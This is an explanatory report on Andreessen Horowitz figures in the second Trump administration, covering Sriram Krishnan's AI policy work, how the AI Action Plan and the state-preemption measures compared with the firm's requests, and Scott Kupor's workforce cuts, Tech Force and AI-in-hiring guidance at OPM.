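# Andreessen Horowitz figures in the second Trump administration and its AI policy

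## Who from Andreessen Horowitz joined the administration, and in what posts?

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm in Menlo Park, California. It uses outside investors' money to buy stakes in young technology companies and keeps a share of the profits when it sells them. Marc Andreessen, who helped create an early web browser, and Ben Horowitz founded it in 2009. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, several people from the firm joined or advised his administration. Two of them had substantial jobs. Sriram Krishnan was senior White House adviser on AI until June 2026, and Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency.

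Federal AI policy in those years came close to what the firm had asked for, and critics have linked this to the appointment of people from the firm. But not everyone with a federal post works on AI policy, and people outside government can also have a great deal of influence on it. This section therefore starts with which posts people from the firm took and how they got them.

### The firm and its turn to Trump

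The firm's best-known investments include Facebook, Airbnb and the crypto exchange Coinbase. Its AI holdings include OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. In 2025 it raised more than $15 billion for new funds, over 18% of all the venture capital allocated in the United States that year, according to Converge Digest's *a16z Details $15B Fundraise with Focus on AI, Crypto, and Infrastructure* (2026). By early 2026 it managed about $90 billion.

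Andreessen Horowitz calls its political programme "Little Tech", its term for startups, as opposed to giants like Google and Amazon, and for the light regulation it wants for them. The firm argues that young companies lack the staff and money to work through complicated rules, so rules that a large company can absorb may put a small one out of business. *Elon Musk isn't the only tech leader*, a January 2025 Washington Post report by Zakrzewski and Alemany, lists what Andreessen and like-minded investors wanted from Trump: repeal of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, less antitrust scrutiny of technology mergers, and fewer investigations and lawsuits against crypto companies. Some of the interests involved are large, though, including OpenAI and Meta, where Andreessen sits on the board.

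Andreessen had supported Democrats before. Botros (2024), in *Marc Andreessen is recruiting and interviewing staff*, notes that Andreessen chose Hillary Clinton over Trump in 2016. He and Horowitz endorsed Trump in the summer of 2024 for two kinds of reasons.

One reason was Biden's policy on AI and crypto. His AI order used emergency powers to make companies test the safety of their systems and report the results to the government, and his regulators had cracked down on crypto. Andreessen said in podcast interviews that he feared for the firm's investments. He and others also complained that regulators had pressured banks to close the accounts of people in crypto, which they called "de-banking". Zakrzewski and Alemany reported that executives could point to specific cases but that there was no evidence of a broad effort to limit cryptocurrencies.

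The founders' other complaint, made in a widely viewed video, was that the Biden administration had not been accessible to them. Access was therefore part of what they wanted from the start, alongside any particular policy. Trump, by contrast, had Andreessen to dinner at his golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey, and put him up for the night. It was their first meeting, and Trump told him that he wanted American technology companies to beat China's.

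Writers on this period often call Andreessen, Musk and their allies the "tech right", a loose label for the technology investors and executives who backed Trump in 2024 and want little regulation of AI and crypto. They have no common organisation, and several run competing funds. Within Trump's coalition, they have an uneasy relationship with the populist right, which distrusts large technology companies and opposes skilled immigration. Stephen Bannon, a former Trump adviser and its best-known voice, warned of "techno-feudalism" and attacked Musk and others as "sociopathic overlords" after Trump sided with Musk on visas for skilled workers. The visa dispute began before the inauguration.

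### How the appointments came about

Andreessen started recruiting almost immediately after the election. Citing the Financial Times, Botros wrote that he had no formal role but was finding and interviewing candidates for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Musk's cost-cutting effort, and putting forward people from his own circle. Andreessen called himself an "unpaid volunteer" and later, in an interview quoted in the Revolving Door Project's *DOGE Agent* (2025), DOGE's "unpaid intern". The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks federal officials' business ties, is openly hostile to the people it profiles in *DOGE Agent*.

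In a December 2024 podcast interview, about five weeks after the election, Andreessen said he had spent "maybe half my time down there since the election", referring to Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. The figure was often repeated, and the headline of Pringle (2024), *Marc Andreessen says half of his time goes to helping Trump*, is slightly stronger than his words. He said he was trying to help in as many ways as he could, but did not claim to be "in the middle of all the decision-making", and said he was staying out of foreign policy.

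Other people described a wider role for Andreessen than he did. Three people familiar with the matter told Zakrzewski and Alemany that he was recruiting across the incoming administration. One person who spoke regularly to Trump said that Andreessen had also advised on candidates for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which is hard to reconcile with staying out of foreign policy. All of them spoke anonymously. They and Andreessen agree that he helped choose staff, but it is much less clear how often his advice was decisive.

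Kupor's case is the best documented. He was the firm's first hire and had worked for Andreessen and Horowitz since 1999, starting at an earlier company of theirs. During the 2024 campaign he told them he would consider a job under Trump, and in September they gave his name to Howard Lutnick, who co-chaired the transition. Lutnick offered him several jobs. Kupor had not previously heard of OPM. *He left Andreessen Horowitz to help Trump downsize the government* (Mathews, 2025) describes his interview with Trump and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, at Mar-a-Lago on December 16, for which he waited five hours in an empty ballroom.

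Kupor has also given a simpler account. Nextgov's *New OPM head plans to cement focus on efficiency* (2025) reports that he said he got the job by answering a general call for people interested in working for the administration, after which his interviewers included Steve Davis, then the operational head of DOGE. The two accounts may both be true, since Kupor could have answered the call and also had his employers recommend him to the person doing the hiring. Most people who answered the call did not have that second advantage.

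Krishnan worked at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter before joining Andreessen Horowitz as a general partner in 2021, and he opened its London office in 2023. He left the firm in November 2024, and Trump named him to the White House the next month. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that Krishnan later said David Sacks, Trump's "czar" for AI and crypto, had recruited him. Krishnan also had ties to Musk, having helped out at Twitter after Musk bought it in 2022.

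### The posts

Federal posts carry different powers. The director of OPM needs Senate confirmation, and then runs an agency and can issue rules. A White House policy adviser doesn't need Senate confirmation and can draft an order or broker an agreement, but someone else must sign it to give it force. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) makes recommendations, which the president can ignore. An informal adviser holds no office. The administration also used "special government employees", temporary workers who may serve up to 130 days a year and keep an outside job. Kupor is not one of them. In April 2025, while the Senate was considering his nomination, Mathews (2025) reported that Kupor was stepping away from active management of dozens of funds but would keep a passive stake in nearly 40 others at the firm.

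| Person | Role at the firm | Post | Kind of post | Dates | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sriram Krishnan | General partner, 2021–2024 | Senior policy adviser for AI | White House staff | Named December 2024; left June 2026 | Outside adviser; raising a venture fund |
| Scott Kupor | First hire; managing partner from 2009 | Director, OPM | Senate-confirmed | Named December 2024; took office July 14, 2025 | In post |
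| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder; still a general partner | Recruiter for the transition and DOGE | Informal, unpaid | From November 2024 | Transition over; DOGE no longer a central body |
| Marc Andreessen | As above | Member, PCAST | Advisory council | From March 2026 | Member |
| Peter Bowman-Davis | Former engineering fellow | Acting chief AI officer, Department of Health and Human Services | Agency official | Before March 2026 | At OpenAI |
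| Brian Quintenz | Head of policy, crypto arm | Chair, Commodity Futures Trading Commission | Senate-confirmed post | Nominated early 2025; withdrawn that autumn | Never took office |

Krishnan's biography at the Milken Institute, an economic think tank, puts his post in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), but press reports before the inauguration said he was expected to join Sacks's team. On June 6, 2026, he announced that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no reason, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (2026) reported that he was planning a new institution for AI policy and meant to keep advising the White House from outside. He is now raising about $500 million for a fund to invest in AI companies,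 according to three people familiar with his plans cited in The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund*.

Kupor is the only person in the table who still has a full-time federal job. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports remarks he made as director in mid-November. He told Mathews that he had wanted a role "focused on very different things" from the firm's interests. The personnel agency is a strange place from which to steer AI policy, though it influences whom the government hires to work on AI.

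Andreessen's PCAST seat is the only formal post listed for him, and it came more than a year into the term. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* listed thirteen first members. The others included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google. Most of these people could get a meeting with the president without a council seat, and Andreessen's appointment made an existing relationship official.

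Bowman-Davis's appointment, reported by the Revolving Door Project, is less significant than Quintenz's nomination. Bowman-Davis was a fellow at the firm, not a partner, and nothing in the project's account suggests that the firm placed him in the health department. Quintenz, the firm's head of policy, was nominated to chair the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives and would gain a large role in crypto under the laws the industry wants. His confirmation would have been very valuable to the firm, but the White House withdrew his nomination before the full Senate voted.

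Some lists of the firm's people in government include anyone who once worked for a company it had funded. The Revolving Door Project names Greg Hogan, a former vice president at comma.ai, a startup with money from the firm. Hogan was chief information officer at OPM from January to September 2025, starting six months before Kupor arrived, and since April 2026 he has run Login.gov, the government's sign-on service. I don't think he belongs in the table. The firm's website listed 1,076 portfolio companies in November 2025, so any administration that hires from the technology industry will end up with some of their former employees. I wouldn't count Musk as one of the firm's people either, though it has invested in SpaceX and xAI.

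### An "Andreessen Horowitz administration"?

While public attention was still on Musk's DOGE, The Information published a chart of more than two dozen technology people around Trump and remarked that "you could practically call this the Andreessen Horowitz administration". The publication counted four current or former partners of the firm in formal or informal roles. Garfinkle (2025) had made much the same remark, qualified by "in some ways", in *The cast of tech characters who will be key* the day after the inauguration.

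Four people is a lot for one venture firm, though it is at most a sixth of those on the chart. The count also gives an unpaid volunteer the same weight as the head of an agency. The table has only two partners who took full-time government jobs.

The two most senior officials on AI, however, did not come from the firm. Sacks co-founded a different venture firm, Craft Ventures. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, was chief of staff at Peter Thiel's investment firm, Thiel Capital, before he served in Trump's first administration, and then became managing director of the data company Scale AI, according to the Revolving Door Project's profile of him. The two men co-chair PCAST. (Sacks gave up the czar's job in March 2026, according to *Sriram Krishnan Steps Down, Leaving Impact on AI Policy in the U.S* (Miller, 2026), although The Next Web was still using the title for him in June.) Sacks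 recruited Krishnan, the one former partner with an AI policy job, and Krishnan's post was in the office that Kratsios runs. Garfinkle herself thought that perhaps nobody's influence was clearer than Thiel's, since Vice President JD Vance had also worked for one of his funds.

The firm still had friends, including Sacks, who was also an investor and wanted many of the same things. At a lunch for technology investors at Mar-a-Lago in December 2024, he promised that Trump would revoke Biden's AI order. The guests included the Andreessen Horowitz partner Katherine Boyle, who had no government post. Axios' *Silicon Valley is coming to Washington D.C*, written before the inauguration, predicted "an access administration for Silicon Valley", which fits the appointments better than the phrase with the firm's name in it.

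## What did Sriram Krishnan do, and did policy match what the firm wanted?

Sriram Krishnan worked on several of the Trump administration's main AI policies between January 2025 and June 2026, but he had no authority to decide any of them. His name is not on the most important documents, so it is hard to tell how much of their content was his. Comparing the policies with what his former firm requested is easier, because both are in writing.

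### The job

Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* describes David Sacks as Krishnan's boss, though Krishnan's biography placed him in OSTP, under Michael Kratsios. Both can be right, since Krishnan could have worked in Kratsios' office while taking direction from Sacks.

Sacks and Kratsios held the formal authority. Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave Sacks's post a part in six sections and Kratsios's post a part in three, but did not mention Krishnan's post.

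Accounts of what Krishnan did are short. The Next Web credits him with a "central role" in the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy of July 2025, and with helping to broker agreements on early access to new models. The South China Morning Post says he was involved in the effort to create a national framework for AI regulation. When Krishnan announced his departure in June 2026, Sacks praised his work on "policy initiatives and international diplomacy", and a White House spokesman called him "a critical asset". Neither compliment identifies a decision that turned out differently because of him.

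### Market share as the goal

Officials often justify AI policy by pointing to a race with China. At an Axios conference, Krishnan said that winning it would mean getting most of the world to use the American "stack" of chips, AI models and applications. "The metric is market share," he said. He suggested measuring it by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, though Axios noted that this would be very hard to do for Chinese systems.

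If the goal is market share, export restrictions work against it, because a country that can't buy American chips has a reason to buy someone else's. Krishnan applied this reasoning even to China. The administration had restricted chip sales there somewhat less than Biden's had. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had attacked this policy at the same conference, arguing that even older American chips help Chinese companies improve models that compete with American ones. Krishnan replied that the sales take revenue away from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and so slow their progress.

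Both effects are plausible, and people disagree about which is larger. Beijing had just told its technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, and Axios suggested that Chinese officials might have accepted Krishnan's argument. That would be a problem for his policy, because American chips can't take customers from Huawei if Chinese companies don't buy them. Axios also noted that the U.S. government was demanding a cut of chipmakers' sales to China, which left American companies with less money to spend on the AI race.

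### The AI Action Plan

Trump commissioned the AI Action Plan three days after his inauguration. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* explains that his order gave his assistants for science and for national security 180 days to write it. OSTP's request for public comments was open from February 6 to March 15, 2025. The official record, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* the request, contains 10,068 responses. The administration published the plan on July 23, and Trump issued three executive orders alongside it on data center permits, "woke AI" in government purchasing, and exports of American AI.

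Kratsios, Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the plan, Rubio in his role as the president's national security adviser. The Wikipedia article *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then a senior policy adviser at OSTP with no tie to Andreessen Horowitz, as its primary staff drafter. Ball's own account, *America's AI Action Plan*, published on Hyperdimensional on the day of the launch, credits the three signatories as authors. He also thanked the people who had answered the consultation and the federal agencies, whose comments he thought had made the plan much stronger. He did not mention Krishnan. Krishnan may still have played the central role that The Next Web gives him, but many other people worked on the text.

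The plan recommends more than 90 actions. Ball described them as steps that agencies could take over one to three years using their existing money and legal powers. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, groups them under three "pillars".

The first pillar is innovation. OSTP would ask businesses which federal rules held them back, and the White House budget office would work with agencies to revise or repeal such rules. The government would buy large language models only from developers whose systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Agencies would give federal employees access to AI tools and encourage open models, which anyone can download and modify. The pillar also includes a research program on interpretability, the study of why a model produces a particular output.

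The second pillar, on infrastructure, would exempt more data center projects from detailed environmental review, open federal land to them, keep power plants from closing early and connect new ones to the grid faster. Under the third, on international policy, the Commerce Department would pursue Krishnan's market-share goal by helping groups of companies sell complete packages of American hardware, models and software to friendly countries.

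But the third pillar also calls for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, including technology to check where advanced chips are, and for new controls on components of chipmaking machines. The AI Action Plan calls denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of national security. That is closer to Amodei's view than to Krishnan's defense of sales to China.

### The plan and the firm's requests

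Andreessen Horowitz answered the consultation in March 2025. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) summarized its submission. Three days later, *A Policy Blueprint for US Investment in AI Talent and Infrastructure* (Perault, 2025) set out the spending requests in more detail.

The firm mainly argued that government should regulate how people use AI rather than how developers build it. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no law dictates how to build a computer, but that the law does stop people from using one to hurt someone. They wanted officials to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection, and to fill any gaps. They also noted that some startups have no lawyer on staff.

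| Issue | What the firm asked for | What the plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Federal leadership on AI models; states police harmful conduct within their borders | Limits on AI funding for states with burdensome rules; a review of conflicts with communications law; no general override | Partly adopted |
| Use instead of development | Enforce existing laws against misuse; no burdensome rules on building models | No general duties on developers, but no statement of the principle, and conditions on models the government buys | Partly adopted |
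| Open models | Continued federal support | A section on encouraging them; developers stay free to choose | Adopted |
| Copyright | A clear statement that existing law protects training on copyrighted work | Nothing | Absent |
| Energy | Federal rules allowing a large expansion of the power grid | Grid expansion, faster permits, federal land | Adopted |
| Workforce | AI literacy, retraining and modernized apprenticeships; jobs labeling data for AI | The first three, with more apprenticeships; no labeling program | Adopted, apart from labeling |
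| Computing power for startups | A National AI Competitiveness Institute; vouchers and grants | Expansion of an existing research program; a better market for renting computing power | Partly adopted |
| Research data | Publication of data from federally funded research in formats suited to AI | Disclosure of non-sensitive datasets that AI models use in federally funded research | Partly adopted |

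The firm did best on energy, workforce and open models, but got less of what it had put first. The funding limits could pressure a state but would leave its AI laws in force, and America's AI Action Plan expressly accepted "prudent" state laws. The plan relied on existing powers, so it could hardly have included a general override. OpenAI acknowledged in its submission that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress.

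The plan was in one respect more lenient on enforcement than the firm's public position. The firm had proposed relying on existing consumer-protection law as the alternative to new rules. Under the plan, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces much of that law, was to review its Biden-era investigations for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation" and reconsider old settlements and orders.

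Much of what the firm and the plan agreed on was also common to the industry. In OpenAI's submission, Lehane (2025) counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and proposed giving companies relief from state rules on the security of advanced models if they voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. He also asked for protection of training on copyrighted work, faster permits for energy projects, and training for electricians and heating and cooling technicians, two trades that the plan also names. He wanted open models to be available alongside closed ones. OpenAI therefore shared most of the firm's requests, including the one on copyright, which the plan left out.

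Anthropic (2025) had rather different priorities. It wanted the government to build up its ability to test powerful models for national security risks, and it proposed 50 additional gigawatts of electricity for AI by 2027. The plan included government testing and a great deal on energy, but no such target. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission. A reader who compared the plan only with Anthropic's filing could have concluded that Anthropic had shaped it.

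None of these lists included a request to allow chip sales to China. Anthropic wanted to ban sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had introduced for the Chinese market, and OpenAI wanted to keep and perhaps extend strict controls on China. The firm did not raise the subject in its two March papers, so Krishnan's position on chips did not come from a request made there.

### From the December order to the March framework

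The administration later moved much closer to the firm's position on state AI laws. In 2025, the House had already passed a moratorium on state and local AI regulation, but the Senate rejected it, according to R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. R Street, a think tank that favors free markets, wanted Congress to try again.

Trump signed his executive order on December 11, 2025. Like the firm, he argued that fifty different sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". He also complained that states were forcing developers to build ideological bias into their models, citing as an example a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". That complaint does not appear in the firm's March papers.

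An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump used lawsuits, money and federal agencies:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to part of their remaining federal broadband money, though not the part for building networks.
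- Other agencies would consider making grants conditional on a state not passing such laws, or agreeing not to enforce those it had.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrode conflicting state rules.
- The FTC would explain when federal law against deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful output.

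Sacks and Kratsios also had to propose legislation. Their proposal could not override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most aspects of data center infrastructure, or a state's own use of AI. The order applied these exceptions only to the proposed legislation, not to the task force's lawsuits.

The White House published that proposal on March 20, 2026. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls it a direct follow-up to the order and says that, unlike the Action Plan, it explicitly asks Congress to act. The proposal's text, in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), is closer to the firm's program than anything in the Action Plan. Under the proposal, states could not regulate AI development, penalize developers when someone else used their models to break the law, or unduly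 burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. States would keep their general powers to protect children and consumers and to prevent fraud. Congress would create no new federal body to regulate AI.

The administration also returned to copyright, which the plan had left out. It said it believes training on copyrighted material is legal, but it wanted the courts to settle the question and asked Congress not to interfere. The firm therefore got the opinion it had sought from the government, but not the legal certainty. The administration also suggested that Congress consider letting copyright holders bargain collectively with AI companies for payment, which the firm had not requested in March 2025.

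By then the firm had updated its own program in *A roadmap for federal AI legislation*, a nine-point plan from December 2025. The roadmap divides responsibility between Washington and the states in nearly the same way as the framework, with federal leadership on development and state power over harmful uses. Both also include protections for children. But a16z wanted a national standard for transparency about AI models, which was more regulation than the White House proposed. The framework has no such standard, although the December order had raised the possibility.

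The framework was a set of requests to Congress, and AGORA still listed it as not enacted in July 2026, just after Krishnan left.

### Early access to new models

The May 2026 agreements fit less easily with light regulation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a testing unit within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release and to take part in AI security research. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) dates the agreements to May 5 and adds that testing can continue after release. Companies may also give CAISI versions with some or all of their safeguards removed, so that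 testers can see what the models can do without them.

The Next Web reported that the government would have 30 days to review each model. NIST's opening description of the agreements gives no number of days, so the figure is best treated as a press report rather than an established term of the deals.

CAISI had announced early-access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under Biden. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, it had since renegotiated them to suit the new administration's priorities. Krishnan therefore helped extend a Biden-era practice to three more companies. The Action Plan had already recommended that CAISI work with developers to evaluate advanced models for national security risks.

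The firm had backed Trump partly because Biden had made companies report safety tests to the government. The May agreements let government testers examine models before their public release, which may be more intrusive. The main difference is that the companies agreed to it, though a company may not be entirely free to refuse when the government is also a large customer. The Defense Department had already blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

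Still, the agreements don't plainly contradict what the firm wanted by then, because its December roadmap included protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks. They also place no duties on small companies. The firm had argued against regulation on the grounds that startups have no lawyers, a concern that doesn't apply to Google or Microsoft.

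## What has Scott Kupor done with AI at the federal personnel agency?

At OPM, Scott Kupor has recruited technologists into government, encouraged agencies to use AI in hiring, and introduced some of the agency's own AI tools. This work affects how many people in government understand AI and how much agencies rely on it to choose staff. It does not regulate AI companies, and such regulation was Andreessen Horowitz's main concern. Kupor's first task, however, was to continue a large reduction of the federal workforce that began before he took office.

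### What OPM controls

OPM sets policy across the government on hiring, pay, job classification, performance management and benefits. It also runs USAJOBS, the site where agencies advertise vacancies, and USA Staffing, the software they use to handle applications. To buy AI sensibly or check that it works, agencies need people who understand it, and OPM's rules affect how quickly agencies can hire them. OPM can also add AI features to its hiring software and advise agencies on using AI to assess applicants.

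OPM's powers are limited. It finds and vets candidates, but agencies decide whether to hire them. It isn't responsible for the military. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the general rules on how agencies use AI, and OPM can only give its view of how those rules apply to hiring.

### The workforce cuts

Kupor was confirmed seven months after his nomination. In the meantime, Chuck Ezell ran OPM as acting director, according to OPM (2025), and DOGE made major personnel decisions through the agency. Kupor told Axios in an interview, *Trump's OPM director*, that the rules had barred him from even entering the building and that he had spoken to Musk once.

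DOGE cut staff at the departments of Veterans Affairs, Education and Energy, among others, and tried to close some agencies. It also came up with the Deferred Resignation Program, under which employees agreed to leave later in the year and kept their pay until then. Kupor defended the program to Axios, arguing that employment law makes targeted layoffs very difficult. At his confirmation hearing in April 2025, he had declined to discuss the firings, though he repeatedly said the government should respect the "dignity and humanity" of its workers.

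Shortly after taking office on July 14, Kupor predicted that the government would eliminate 300,000 roles by the end of 2025, cutting its civilian workforce from about 2.4 million to 2.1 million. He told Mathews that about 90% of the cuts so far had come from resignations, early retirements and buyouts rather than layoffs. OPM would lose about 1,000 people, a third of its staff, by the end of the year. His team was checking whether it had "cut too deep" in places.

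According to the final figures in Rogelberg (2026), *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*, 386,826 people left the federal workforce in 2025 and about 122,000 joined. The net loss of 264,000 was somewhat below Kupor's forecast. New hires were down 55% from 2024, so part of the reduction came from not replacing people who left.

About 17,000 of the departures, or 4%, were formal layoffs. That figure excludes workers whom agencies fired individually. Kupor told Axios that agencies had fired about 5,800 probationary employees, most of whom are new to their jobs, and including them raises the share to about 6%. These figures are consistent with his 90% claim, but they don't show that the other workers wanted to leave, because many resigned while their agencies were threatening layoffs.

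The number of departures Kupor caused is harder to determine, because many people who left after July had accepted DOGE's offer before he arrived. But he supported the goal and described OPM's job as the "institutionalization" of what DOGE had started.

### The U.S. Tech Force

Kupor's largest AI project is the U.S. Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025. It aims to place about 1,000 technology specialists, mainly people early in their careers, in federal agencies for two years to speed up the government's use of AI. Kupor also wanted a younger workforce. He told Axios that only 7% of federal workers were under 30, compared with 24% of workers elsewhere.

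Tech Force launched with about 25 technology companies as partners, and more joined later. The companies offer training and mentors, and promise to consider members for jobs afterwards. They can also nominate their own employees, who become paid federal workers and may later return to the company. To help expand the program, OPM brought back Amanda Scales, a DOGE leader who had been the agency's chief of staff and before that had run recruitment at Musk's xAI.

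Hiring has been slow. FedScoop reported that OPM began offering candidates to agencies around April 2026. By May, agencies had hired about 200, and 10 of them had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, half the target for the first group. Kupor said the program was "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson said it would reach its goal.

A shortage of applicants doesn't seem to be the cause. In *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026), a June memo, Kupor told agencies that 1,829 qualified technology candidates were available to hire immediately, including people from Tech Force and a scholarship program. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said the same month that agencies took a long time to bring new people on board. Pete Waterman, who directs a federal program for approving cloud services, blamed the preference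 hiring law gives veterans. His post about it led to temporary administrative leave.

OPM has also created versions of Tech Force for particular agencies. NASA Force began in March 2026, and the Pentagon followed in June with "War Force". *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) described it as part of the larger Tech Force program. Kupor said in November that he planned more agency versions.

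Much of this resembles what the Biden administration did. Newhouse (2026) noted in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* that Biden's officials had also used job sites for college students, postings shared by several agencies, and technology recruiting programs. One of these programs, the U.S. Digital Corps, has offered fellowships to early-career technologists since 2021. Kupor spoke when its largest class yet graduated in July 2026, according to *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026).

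Biden's OPM had also made it easier to hire AI specialists, as his executive order on AI required. Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* (2024) describes a memo that let agencies use faster direct hiring for certain AI jobs and make temporary appointments. Tech Force is larger than a typical fellowship, but its most distinctive feature is the formal role it gives companies.

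### AI in hiring

The federal government takes 87 days on average to hire someone, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, and Trump's hiring plan set a target of 80. OPM wants to use AI to help meet that target. In spring 2026, it extended USA Class, a tool that helps write job descriptions, to everyone using USA Staffing, according to CDO Magazine.

On August 27, 2026, Kupor advised all agencies to adopt AI throughout the hiring process in a memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026). The memo mostly concerns a category in OMB's rules called "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's access to a job. For such uses, the agency must test the system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it for harm, unless its chief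 AI officer waives a requirement. OMB presumes that AI used to screen or hire people is high-impact, but an agency can document why a particular use is not.

Kupor listed four common uses that OPM considers generally outside the category:

| Use of AI | Why OPM generally considers it outside | What would make it high-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job descriptions, announcements and interview questions | An official reviews, revises and adopts the draft | The official adopts it without a substantive, documented review |
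| Screening résumés, summarizing applications and scoring candidates | An official checks the application itself and bases the decision on it | The official simply approves the AI's output, or cannot trace a score to its source |
| Checking a file before the final job offer | The AI only points out missing documents and possible errors | The output affects a candidate's rating, ranking or eligibility |
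| Analyzing past hiring | The results are statistics about completed hiring | Someone uses them in a decision about an individual, which needs its own assessment |

Under the memo, the official must reach an independent judgment rather than just approve the result, and the file must show that judgment. Agencies must still follow the laws on veterans' preference, disability and privacy, whichever category they choose.

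OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, argued that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the high-impact category goes back to a similar process that began under Biden. In the same article, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said the clear instructions were generally a positive step, but objected that a tool can strongly influence a decision without formally making it, and so escape the safeguards. Anex-Ries considered the evaluation of applicants the most striking example.

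I think that objection is strong, because the memo's two aims conflict. Screening software saves the most time when officials don't read every application closely, but OPM's exemption depends on their doing so. An official with hundreds of applications may come to rely on the summaries while recording each decision as independent. The agency could then skip some safeguards, including the tests that would show whether the AI was wrongly rejecting people. Kupor did call for agencies to check samples of the AI's work, particularly where it would remove someone from consideration. But the memo is advice, and OMB's rules take precedence if the two differ.

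### Staffing plans and a chatbot

Kupor's *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans* (2026), dated July 30, sets out how agencies should plan their hiring for the 2027 fiscal year. Newhouse (2026), in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*, reported a target that at least 33% of people hired from outside government be early in their careers. According to CDO Magazine, agencies must also make at least 60% of their competitive hires from shared candidate lists, test the technical skills of all outside candidates, and report progress every quarter. These targets apply to far more jobs than Tech Force does, though most of those jobs have nothing to do with AI.

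In October 2026 OPM released a test version of a chatbot that answers questions about the federal workforce, such as the average salary in each state. According to FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model turns a question into a database query, the system runs it on OPM's public data, and the user can see the exact query behind each answer. Showing the query makes errors easier to find than in a chatbot that answers from its training data. OPM's chatbot can't yet combine different data tables.

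Gabe Menchaca, who worked on workforce policy in Biden's White House, called the chatbot "a great step forward for usability" and praised several years of work on OPM's data that began before Trump returned to office. Bernhard Kluger, an OPM official under Obama, was also impressed, but pointed out that the chatbot couldn't provide the number of probationary employees the government had fired in 2025. The public therefore can't easily use it to check Kupor's figure of 5,800.

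### The conflict-of-interest question

Kupor's ethics agreement required him to leave Andreessen Horowitz. *Trump appointee Scott Kupor resigns from some a16z funds, boards* (Mathews, 2025) reports that he stopped managing 32 funds and kept 38 passive stakes. His *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (Kupor, 2025) lists interests in the same 32 funds and six related ones, so he appears to have stayed invested in every fund he stopped managing. Those funds include one for AI infrastructure and one for AI applications.

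The agreement also said Kupor would forfeit any unvested carried interest. Carried interest is the share of a fund's profits that goes to its managers, and the unvested part is what they have not yet earned through length of service. The disclosure shows that the firm agreed to vest all of it before he entered government, which would have left him nothing to forfeit. He also reported $305,000 in severance. He valued his carried interest in each of two older funds at more than $50 million, so he still has a large personal stake in how well the firm's investments do.

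Kupor told Mathews that he saw no conflict because his post gave him no influence over matters that interest Andreessen Horowitz. A spokeswoman for the firm also said there were no conflicts. Kupor told Axios that he had discussed a job at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investment firms and has brought cases against crypto companies. This supports his argument, because he would have had far more power over the firm's business there.

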